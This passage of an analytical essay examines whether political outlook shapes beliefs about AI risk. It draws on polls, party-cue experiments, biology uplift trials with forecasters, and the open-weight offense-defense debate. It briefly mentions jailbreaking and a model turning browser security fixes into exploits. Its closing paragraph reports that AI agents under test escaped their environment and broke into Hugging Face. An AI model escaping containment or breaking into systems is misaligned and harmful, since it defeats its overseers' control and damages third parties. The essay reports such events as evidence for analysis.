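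The autumn campaigns divided less neatly by party than these statements suggest. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that voters blamed on data centers, according to a review of the midterms by the law firm WilmerHale. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that AI development must slow down. Republican Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk."

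On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to the national security website Lawfare, and they did not return until July 1. This was about the strongest kind of state control over AI that anyone had proposed, and the Republican administration used it three months before the president called the safety warnings baseless. A Republican voter who went by the administration's actions would have drawn a very different conclusion from one who went by what Trump said in Ireland. Export controls are a national security power, and Republican legislators had also been relaxed about military and police uses of AI, so the party may object less to state control when it looks like defense.

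By September, Republican voters had not adopted the president's position. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77% of them approved of his performance overall, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% weren't sure. More thought he put innovation first (42%) than safety (28%), yet 73% put safety first themselves. People usually know where their party stands on an issue that has become a marker of party identity, so their uncertainty suggests that AI had not become one.

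Voters also did not clearly favor either party on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a September poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans on the issue. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports a small lead for Democrats in a poll of October 1-5. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job.

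Some polling suggests that leaders still have some influence. In the Harris Poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said that their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, and Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured some in his party. When ARI's pollsters told Republican voters that Trump was considering government tests of advanced AI before release, 77% supported the idea. But all 750 respondents heard his name, so the poll doesn't show how many would have supported testing without it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, which suggests that support might have been high anyway.

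### Copying a leader or misjudging the evidence

The party gap could come from party cues or from biased processing of evidence. If people follow cues, Democrats and Republicans disagree because they hear different leaders, whereas biased processing would make their beliefs diverge even if they heard the same message from the same person. Researchers can distinguish these explanations with experiments but not with polls.

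*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), a preregistered experiment published in August, tested both on a vaccine that was new to the participants, who were American adults. Some read information about it, some read misinformation, and others read the misinformation followed by a correction, which the researchers attributed to either Democratic or Republican leaders.

The misinformation made Democrats and Republicans think the vaccine more harmful, by about the same amount. This is evidence against biased processing, or at least against the idea that one party is more easily misled. The correction reduced perceived harm only when it came from leaders of the participant's own party, and this effect was about equal in both parties. The study concludes that vaccine attitudes diverged in the 2010s mainly because of what leaders said.

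That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is also consistent with Kahan's theory. Participants had never heard of the vaccine, so they had no group position on it to defend, and Kahan would also expect the misinformation to affect everyone alike. People who ignored a correction from the other party's leaders may have been protecting their standing in their group, or just showing ordinary caution toward a source they didn't trust.

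*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on AI itself, which omitted party labels. In October and early November 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy read either a fictitious politician's statement about AI, automation and the economy or no statement. The optimistic version promised new jobs and support for the technology, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

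With no statement, 64% of participants wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements mostly moved people who had started on the other side. For example, only people who started out pessimistic became less keen on intervention after the optimistic statement. If participants had been defending their existing opinions, the opposite should have happened.

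The researchers also asked whether participants would sign one of three online petitions, and 45% of those who had read no statement said they would. That share was about 3 points lower among those who had read the optimistic or the balanced statement, but the pessimistic statement made no clear difference. Among those still willing to sign, more chose the balanced petition after reading the optimistic or the balanced statement. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces polarization, and suggest that this is why few politicians had emphasized the issue. They found no significant differences by political ideology. They also measured participants' worldviews on Kahan's scales, but the characteristics they single out as making people more likely to polarize are age, being out of work, dislike of technology, and having a job that AI might affect.

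The politician in this experiment had no party, so "politicizing" is a strong word for what happened. The experiment shows that people will listen to an argument about AI when they can't tell which side it comes from, but in an election year they usually can. Participants also had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, whereas voters can ignore political messages. The effects on policy preferences had vanished when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. The statements concerned jobs, so the results show how people handle arguments about AI in general, not how they handle a trial of misuse uplift.

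*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in five Republican states and Michigan. Each person heard about one candidate for Congress, whose party and position on AI the researchers chose at random, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

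Trump voters were more willing to support Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Harris voters felt the same way about Democrats. Trump voters nationally were roughly neutral toward candidates who favored limiting state regulation of AI, and those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly disliked such candidates, although the president also favored limits. So voters hold some opinions about AI that they don't take from their leaders. But a candidate who protects children is easy to like, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge.

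An experiment on misuse uplift could combine the strengths of these designs. Before reading the same trial result, a third of participants would learn that Trump takes such risks seriously, a third that he dismisses them, and a third nothing about him. They would then estimate how much AI increases a novice's chance of success. If Republicans gave lower estimates only after learning that Trump dismisses the risk, they would be following a cue. If they gave lower estimates than Democrats even when told nothing about him, the cause would have to be something else, such as different priors or biased processing. The June withdrawal order makes both descriptions of Trump believable.

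### Would partisan champions harm the cause?

Some people who work on AI safety worry that the cause will lose Republicans if Democrats adopt it, and that donors who fund partisan groups will alienate the other side. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, garrison (2026) argues that these worries come from misunderstanding how popular issues work. In garrison's view, a politician who takes up a position the public already agrees with looks better without making the position look worse.

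The post gives several examples. Trump retreated on tariffs after intense partisan criticism, because the policy was unpopular and the criticism hurt him. Republican attacks on Joe Biden's handling of the border did not make him want looser border policy. When Sanders came out against Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing commentators said that they disliked him but agreed. According to the post, Trump may be the only person who can halt frontier AI development, and the way to move him is to make the issue as prominent as possible, which requires people with large audiences, most of whom are partisan.

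The polls support part of this. Safety standards are very popular, and conservatives' fear that AI will end humanity stayed about the same while liberals' fear rose by 19 points. If Democratic alarm had provoked a backlash, conservatives' fear should have fallen.

Those who worry that AI risk will become partisan can reply that the examples are mostly about presidents giving way under pressure, and so are weak evidence of what voters believe. A president may adopt a popular climate measure, for example, while his supporters go on doubting the science. The vaccine experiment also supports the concern about polarization, because the correction had no effect on people who heard it from the other party's leaders. Conservatives' level of fear held steady, but warnings about AI became much more prominent between 2023 and 2026, and without partisan messengers conservatives might have grown more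 worried too.

Which side is right depends partly on what the advocates are trying to do. Partisan allies can help pass one popular law, because that takes pressure on a few politicians. But keeping a factual question, such as how much AI helps people cause harm, open to evidence for years takes people in both parties who will accept an unwelcome result, and they are easier to find before the parties have taken sides. Both camps in this debate, including garrison, want more money and support for right-wing groups that take AI risk seriously.

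## Biological misuse: do forecasts change when trial results arrive?

In biology, researchers have directly measured one kind of misuse uplift and asked forecasters to predict the result beforehand, which makes it possible to check whether beliefs about uplift respond to evidence. Polls can show how many people fear that AI will help terrorists, but their answers can't be scored as right or wrong.

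These trials use a method from medicine. Researchers recruit people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assign half to use AI models and the internet, and half to use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and scientists who don't know who had AI judge the results. Uplift is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet-only group's. Researchers include the internet-only group to answer the objection that a novice could have learned the same things without AI.

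A trial like this can't show how many people want to cause an epidemic, or how many of them could get the equipment. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that access to biological knowledge is one part of a longer chain. Estimating risk from uplift takes judgment, so researchers turned to forecasters.

### What the experts said would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, carried out between December 2024 and February 2025. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

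Most respondents expected AI to reach that level after 2030. In April 2025, two months after the survey closed, testers reported that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it. Based on their own answers, the experts should then have raised their risk estimates about fivefold. The institute told TIME in July 2025 that it planned to survey the same people again, but no known publication reports the new answers.

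A second panel, which the institute surveyed some months later for the trial described below, provides a rough check. Its median estimate for 2028 was also 0.3%, even though its definition of an outbreak was slightly wider and o3's score was public by then. The panels may have had few members in common, so this doesn't prove that any expert failed to change their forecast as they had said they would. Experts who in 2024 imagined an AI that could beat virologists may have assumed it could do much else too, then seen a year later that the real one couldn't. Discounting the test for that reason would be sensible, but the resulting forecasts would look the same as those of experts who had never meant to change their minds.

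The median expert on the first panel put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. With safeguards in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, close to its starting level.

The safeguards differ a good deal in how much they centralize control of AI. A legal requirement that the most capable models have closed weights is centralization in the plainest sense. Measures against jailbreaking, meaning tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, don't sound like centralization, but they work best when a company runs the model on its own computers and can watch how people use it. The remaining safeguard would oblige companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. That is regulation, but it leaves control of AI where it is. In early 2026 the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to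 require it, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

The 0.4% estimate is for all of these measures together, so it doesn't show how much the closed weights contribute. A libertarian could accept every number in the survey and support only the DNA checks. If he instead denies that AI adds to the risk, even though he could tolerate the cheapest remedy, solution aversion is a less plausible explanation.

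### The trial and its forecasters

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked with low-risk materials on tasks that model parts of making a virus, and the AI models had their safety filters switched off. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was how many people in each group completed all three core tasks.

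Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Before anyone outside knew this, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the two success rates (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The last column below divides one median by the other, which only approximates the uplift each group expected.

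| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Nearly everyone's forecasts were too high. The virologists overestimated the success rates the most, but they expected the least uplift. Their error came mostly from expecting novices to do well with or without AI. Seventeen people is a small group, and the differences between the three kinds of forecaster were not statistically significant.

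The result is weaker evidence than it first appears. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A rough calculation shows how far the main result should move a fair reader. Allow the underlying success rate to take whatever value fits best in each case, and the numbers 4 of 77 and 5 of 76 are about 2.6 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the success rate. Someone choosing between those two possibilities who started at 50% for a doubling should drop to 28%. Someone who started at 80% should drop to 61% and would still think a doubling more likely than not. (Ann and Ben were in the same position earlier, with a likelihood ratio of 3.)

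The results on individual tasks lean slightly the other way. The AI group did better on four of the five, and a model pooling all of them put uplift for a typical task at about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and they disclose this. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes the overall result as a positive trend that falls short of significance. That description is fair, though a skeptic may wonder whether a result leaning slightly toward safety would also have been called a trend.

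Participants also changed their beliefs about uplift between the second and eighth weeks. Those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### How far the forecasters moved

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

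Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how their estimates of outbreak risk would change if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and got various results. If 5% of each group succeeded, the median estimate was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, it was 0.7%. By these estimates, a fivefold uplift would only roughly double the risk, because much else has to happen before a skilled novice causes an epidemic.

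These answers allow a crude test if we assume that each doubling of uplift multiplies risk by the same factor. The forecasters had expected an uplift of about 2.3, but the trial found none. Their answers imply that this result should cut the risk by about a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the median forecast fell by that amount. The match is closer than the data can support, because the figures are rounded and the actual change could be anywhere from zero to twice as large. The hypothetical trial also used later models than the real one.

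A more serious problem is that these figures are medians. The median might look just as good if half the panel had moved twice as far as they said they would and the other half had not moved at all, and identity-protective cognition would show up in that difference between the halves. Parry and colleagues do not report whether each person moved as far as they had said.

The 30 forecasters who didn't change their estimates may have had good reasons. A forecaster who thinks an attacker would most likely be a trained biologist would learn little from a trial of undergraduates, and most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer said they worried more about sophisticated actors than novices. The trial less easily explains why nine forecasters raised their estimates. They may have been reacting to other news, since AI can change a lot in three months. Everyone in the second survey had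 seen the trial result, so there is no comparison group to show how much of any change the trial caused.

The estimates also came closer together. At the start, a quarter of forecasters were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%. Parry and colleagues take the narrowing as a sign that the evidence built agreement. It probably did in part, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, and people often move toward the middle of a group regardless of the facts.

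The panels expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass a written test, and then overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Given errors in both directions, they don't seem determined either to find danger or to avoid finding it.

### One result, two readings

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* describes how readers disagreed about the trial. Some said it confirmed that hands-on skill, which no chatbot can provide, is a real barrier. Others said it showed only that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough yet.

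*Propaganda or Science*, a forum post defending open models that appeared before the results of Active Site's trial, asks for evidence that AI supplies information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that the lack of this information is what stops them from making bioweapons. The trial tests both, because the control group had the internet and success required finishing the work. A skeptic who cites the trial is therefore applying a standard that skeptics had set before the results.

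A second trial appeared in the same month and had the opposite result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review describes the evidence on laboratory work as mixed and suggests that uplift is probably much greater for digital analysis. The trial passes the post's first test but can't address the second, so a skeptic can consistently say that it isn't enough. The same skeptic would have to accept a large uplift if a laboratory trial as good as Active Site's found one. Skeptics haven't had to do so yet, because the laboratory result supported their view.

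Some opponents of restriction don't dispute uplift. In the discussion under *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, one participant, who admits to being practically a layman, agrees that releasing open models adds to the danger but calls restricting them disproportionate. This is the reverse of solution aversion, because the participant accepts the problem despite disliking the remedy.

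Researchers at SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, are among the more worried. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the research organization RAND reread the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly at one planning stage, which could be done entirely on a computer. They found that only 29 had gone on to use a plan that could have worked, and that the AI had often given bad advice. Of those 29, 12 (41%) completed the task, compared with the 21% that the original count implied. So some of the failures that looked like a lack of hands-on skill were due to the AI's mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more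 uplift.

This is a good investigation, and it makes a testable prediction. The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, though, because the 29 who got the planning right were likely the more able ones. People also tend to examine only surprising results this closely, and nobody can know whether SecureBio would have searched the notebooks so thoroughly if AI had come out well ahead.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more from authority in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They draw on about 60 years of laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists to warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' lack of it. The warning may be right, but in Parry's survey the virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were the worst at judging how novices would do in a laboratory.

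One obvious way to look for double standards is to ask whether people would have raised the same objections to the opposite result, but this is harder than it sounds.

| Objection | Result it counts against | Would it count equally against the opposite result? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few participants | No uplift in the laboratory | Yes, since small trials that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it |
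| The models are out of date | No uplift in the laboratory | No, since uplift from an old model suggests at least as much from a new one |
| Novices are not the likeliest attackers | No uplift in the laboratory | Largely, since a big gain for novices would still leave experts unmeasured |
| Answering questions is not laboratory work | Fourfold uplift at a computer | No, since AI that didn't help even there would hardly help in a laboratory |

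There are good reasons to raise two of the four objections against only one kind of result. For example, someone who cites the age of the models only against null results may be reasoning well. Objections about sample size are a better test for bias. A person who dismissed Active Site's trial as too small and then celebrated a positive trial of the same size would be showing bias, whatever their politics.

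The source of a trial matters less here than in most arguments about AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped pay for Active Site's trial but had no authority over its design. Critics who suspect AI companies of exaggerating danger to win protective regulation have to explain why the group funded a study that made the danger look smaller. Critics who suspect the companies of downplaying danger can more easily hold the funding against the trial.

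People who accept the trial's result can still disagree about what to do. A co-author of the trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), says the result points to a lower risk than most experts had inferred from written tests. The co-author also urges companies to build safeguards before any trial proves them necessary, because they take months to develop, and warns that relying on periodic trials makes sense only for releases that a company can reverse. A reader can therefore want strict limits on open-weight models without exaggerating uplift.

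### Nobody asked about politics

None of these studies reports its participants' politics. The 2025 survey describes its experts by field and degree. Parry and colleagues compare superforecasters with specialists, and accurate forecasters with the rest. The trial recorded education, reasoning ability and experience with biology and AI. Nobody measured the worldviews of the people whose readings were just described, and guessing their politics from their views of open models would assume the connection in question.

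A study could fill the gap with existing materials. Researchers would measure participants' worldviews several weeks before the rest of the study, so that participants don't connect the two parts. Kahan's two scales would cover most of the worldview measurement, with added questions about police, surveillance and defense powers and about trust in government and in AI companies.

Participants would then estimate the chance that AI at least doubles a novice's success in the laboratory, and say what their estimate would be after a trial that found uplift and after an equally good one that found none. A participant might answer 40% now, 60% after the first result and 25% after the second. These answers are consistent only if she also thinks the trial has about a 43% chance of finding uplift, because her current estimate must equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely she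 thinks each result is. A participant who says that either result would raise the estimate has misunderstood the question or isn't answering it.

A random third of the participants would then read about Active Site's trial, another third about the computer-based trial, and the rest about something unrelated. Both results are real, so the experiment would not need a made-up scientist or study. The participants who read the unrelated story would be the comparison group that the forecasters' follow-up lacked.

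The measure is the gap between the update each person promised and the one they made. Because the promise already reflects the person's prior and their trust in such trials, this avoids much of the problem in the gun experiments, where people who wanted a conclusion also tended to expect it. Suppose that libertarians who read about the computer-based trial promise to move 12 points toward uplift but move only 5, while those who read about Active Site's trial move as far as they promised. If statists show the opposite pattern, biased handling of evidence is the natural explanation. If both camps start far apart but keep their promises, they are disagreeing like Ann and Ben.

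Motive could still influence the promises. A libertarian might say in advance that no positive trial would move him much, and then keep his word. The researchers should therefore also compare each person's promises for null and positive results. Someone who says a null result would move him 20 points, but an equally rigorous positive one only 2, has revealed a bias before seeing any data. Making a promise may also shame people into fairness, so the researchers should ask only half the sample for one.

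The main practical problem would be sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two camps, researchers would need about 250 people in each camp for each trial the participants read about. Splitting the institute's 65 forecasters by worldview would leave perhaps a dozen in each camp. Researchers could recruit enough members of the public, as Kahan did for his experiments, but to get enough answers from the specialists whose opinions reach legislators, they would have to ask the same questions each time someone ran a new trial and pool the answers. METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, and adding two pages of questions about values to the next one would cost little by comparison.

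## Open-weight models: does political outlook predict who thinks defenders will win?

Trials with novices can measure misuse uplift, but they can't settle the offense-defense balance, which also depends on how defenders respond once attackers have the new tool. A software company may send a fix to millions of computers within days, while a small hospital keeps running the old version because it has nobody to install the new one. Defense also differs by field. Programmers can close a security hole in an afternoon, but a new vaccine takes months to make and longer to distribute. With persuasion, it isn't obvious what would count as a successful defense.

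Some people have looked to history for an answer. Deaths in conflict show no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons, which might suggest that defenders usually catch up. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, an online essay, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between offense and defense. If an invader is certain to win, for example, the victims may surrender, so few people die. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes international relations scholars as confused about how to measure the balance and even about its central variables.

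### Why more AI could help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied how the balance between attackers and defenders changes as both invest more. They modeled a ground invasion and a cyberattack that exploits undiscovered software flaws, using contest success functions, which calculate the attacker's chance of winning from each side's investment. In both models, extra investment by both sides favors the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

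An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten security flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and each has the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes what it finds, so the attacker needs to find at least one flaw that the defender missed. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. For ten flaws, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10. The last column of the table assumes a defender that fixes only 90% of the flaws it finds.

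| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker succeeds, defender fixes all it finds | Attacker succeeds, defender fixes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% |

If AI raises both sides' chance of finding a flaw from 1% to 10%, the program becomes much less safe, but if AI raises it from 50% to 99%, the program becomes much safer, provided the defender fixes every flaw it finds. Two people could accept this model and still disagree about open-weight models because they disagree about how likely each side is to find a flaw in today's software.

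In the last column, the defender leaves one flaw in ten unpatched, and the attacker succeeds 65% of the time even if both sides find every flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's findings, includes a real example from October 2026. GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users.

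### The main positions, in their holders' own terms

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to American AI politics updated just after the November midterms, sorts participants into six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. This grouping is a useful starting point, although each faction's own statements complicate it.

According to Gage, the Tech Right believes that regulation entrenches the biggest companies and helps China. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of its main donors, gave $25 million to its political network for the midterms. In a 2023 essay, he argued that governments should use AI to strengthen society's defenses and put no barriers in the way of open-source AI. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July 24 open letter against restricting open-weight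 models.

The signatories' main factual claim is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. They are politically committed to competition, since they don't want critical technology "in the hands of a few providers." They acknowledge that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, reduces the dispute to power. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) quotes Sacks as writing that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute," while Sacks's side considers it "too powerful to centralize." Someone could agree with Sacks on this regardless of whether attackers or defenders gain more.

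Amodei answered the open letter in a statement Anthropic published on July 27. He wrote that he had never advocated banning open-weight models and that he agreed with much of the letter. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Biology worries him most, because an attacker with a capable enough model might move quickly, while defense against a new pathogen takes years even in the best case. He wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

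The two sides are closer on the facts than this exchange suggests. Amodei rejects the idea that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers," but the signatories don't claim that. They say that defenders need comparable models, which could be true even if attackers gained more. Amodei also expects testing before release to show which side gains more. Testing can show what a model would help an attacker do, but the balance also depends on how quickly hospitals install fixes or factories produce a vaccine, which testing can't show.

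The best-known case for stronger global governance comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2019 compared inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would by default destroy civilization, and humanity has not drawn one so far. Bostrom argued that if a black ball allowed small groups to cause mass destruction, the world would need far more effective policing and global governance to survive. This political conclusion depends on the factual claim that such a technology may exist. He also recognized that this kind of policing and governance could produce tyranny.

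Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considers this kind of solution dangerous in itself. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, quotes one of Bostrom's scenarios, in which everyone wears a surveillance device called a "freedom tag," as an example of extreme centralized control. He argues that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He points out that government-funded research may have caused the COVID pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.

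Buterin's program, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (d/acc), is to develop technologies that favor defense, such as air filtering, early detection of epidemics, and vaccines that any modern hospital could make from public instructions. He treats the offense-defense balance as something people can change by choosing what to build. He is politically committed to dispersed power, and he connects this commitment to a factual claim that free societies thrive when defense is easy. When attack is easy, he expects either catastrophe or a protector who takes charge permanently.

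In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Buterin added that a field where attackers have the advantage isn't necessarily disastrous, because fields that favor defense can compensate. This is plausible for warfare, where cannons defeated castles without making conquest easy everywhere. It is less convincing when the dangers are very different, since secure computers would do little to stop an epidemic.

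Egalitarian critics object to the terms of the debate. Scott's (2026) *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* compares the open-weights letter with *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of AI companies organized four days later. That second letter, which drew more than 1,300 signatures, asks the US government to support an international effort to slow development of the most advanced AI. Scott expects both to lead to a two-tier arrangement, in which AI spreads through society while a few companies keep the most powerful systems and help write the rules for them. This argument does not depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more. It fits Gage's description of AI Populists in *AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the guide, as people who start by asking who has power.

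### Fits and misfits

Identity-protective cognition predicts that libertarians will expect defenders to win and that statists will stress the dangers of wide access. The table compares the positions on both points.

| | Who gains more from wide access? | Who should control advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Defenders can keep up if nobody restricts them | Many competing companies and users |
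| Amodei | Possibly attackers, above all in biology | Companies, subject to mandatory testing |
| Bostrom | Attackers, if humanity draws a black ball | In that case, much stronger global institutions |
| Buterin | Attackers in some fields, unless people build defenses | Nobody in particular, with an emergency brake |
| Scott | Takes no position | Not the companies that build it |

Andreessen fits the theory's prediction for libertarians well. Bostrom makes the kind of argument the theory predicts from statists, though he treats strong government as a regrettable necessity.

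Buterin doesn't fit the theory, which would lead us to expect him to play down the danger of AI. He places himself in the classical liberal tradition, distrusts central authority and thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, yet he fears that superintelligent AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. He also rejected the common complaint that SB-1047, a California AI safety bill, threatened open source.

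Buterin would start with legal liability, including liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that weren't enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90-99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, signed an authorization every week. The signatures would cover every chip at once, so nobody could use the system to favor one company or country.

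This is close to the reverse of solution aversion. Buterin disliked the remedy, but he looked for one he disliked less rather than doubting the danger. He says the most compelling objection to his earlier essay came from critics in AI safety, who argued that superintelligence might be only a few years away, too soon for defensive technology alone to protect people. That factual argument led him to say which regulations he would support, but he remained just as committed to dispersed power.

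Other alliances also don't fit the predictions. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split on the American right between technology libertarians such as Andreessen and nationalist populists such as Steve Bannon. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was seeking common ground with libertarian lawmakers on the right about surveillance. Egalitarians and libertarians can agree about the state's power over citizens even if they disagree about how much power companies should have over customers.

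People who favor a strong state can also have reasons to like open models. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan treats open-weight models as a geopolitical advantage because other countries might adopt them as a standard. A year later, officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Someone who wants American power to grow could support both policies, whatever the balance between attackers and defenders.

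Some of these cases don't fit neatly into Gage's guide. According to the earlier edition, "democratize AI" means deregulated open source to Andreessen Horowitz but public ownership and access to Mozilla and AI Populists. Yet Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz signed the same letter on open weights. The November edition lists Alliance for a Better Future among the Tech Right's allies, but The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* calls the group socially conservative and quotes its adviser Brad Littlejohn comparing unconstrained AI development to a runaway train.

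The guide can't be used to test the theory, because it defines factions partly by the policies they support. Libertarians who want tight control of AI, for example, would be hard to identify in it.

### Which came first, and who profits

Where political outlook and belief correlate, the belief may have come first. Bostrom argues explicitly from a possible fact to a political conclusion, so anyone he persuades will both fear attackers and favor stronger government.

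Business interest explains some positions better than political outlook does. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia, which sells chips for training and running models, benefits when model development is spread among many firms, none strong enough to design its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the letter's first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

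Sacks similarly accuses Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells closed models, of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei replies that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt smaller companies or less capable models.

The link between companies' interests and their positions became less clear when OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, added their names to the open-weights letter. A ban on Chinese models would have protected both from cheap competitors, so their signatures are some evidence against pure self-interest, though they may also have seen signing as an easy way to gain goodwill. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly say he opposed a ban.

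Artzi, an academic, is a more telling case. He says open models are a lifeline for his own research, yet he accepts that the security concerns "are not invalid" and that regulators may find it easier to oversee a few large companies. People who concede a point against their own interest are probably responding to the argument.

Financial interest and political outlook are also hard to separate, because people choose their work. An investor who distrusts central control will tend to fund companies that such control would hurt, and will then have both a political and a financial motive to believe that defenders will win.

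### What each camp said about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The break-in gave both camps new evidence at the same time, so it is a rough test of whether people change their views in response to it.

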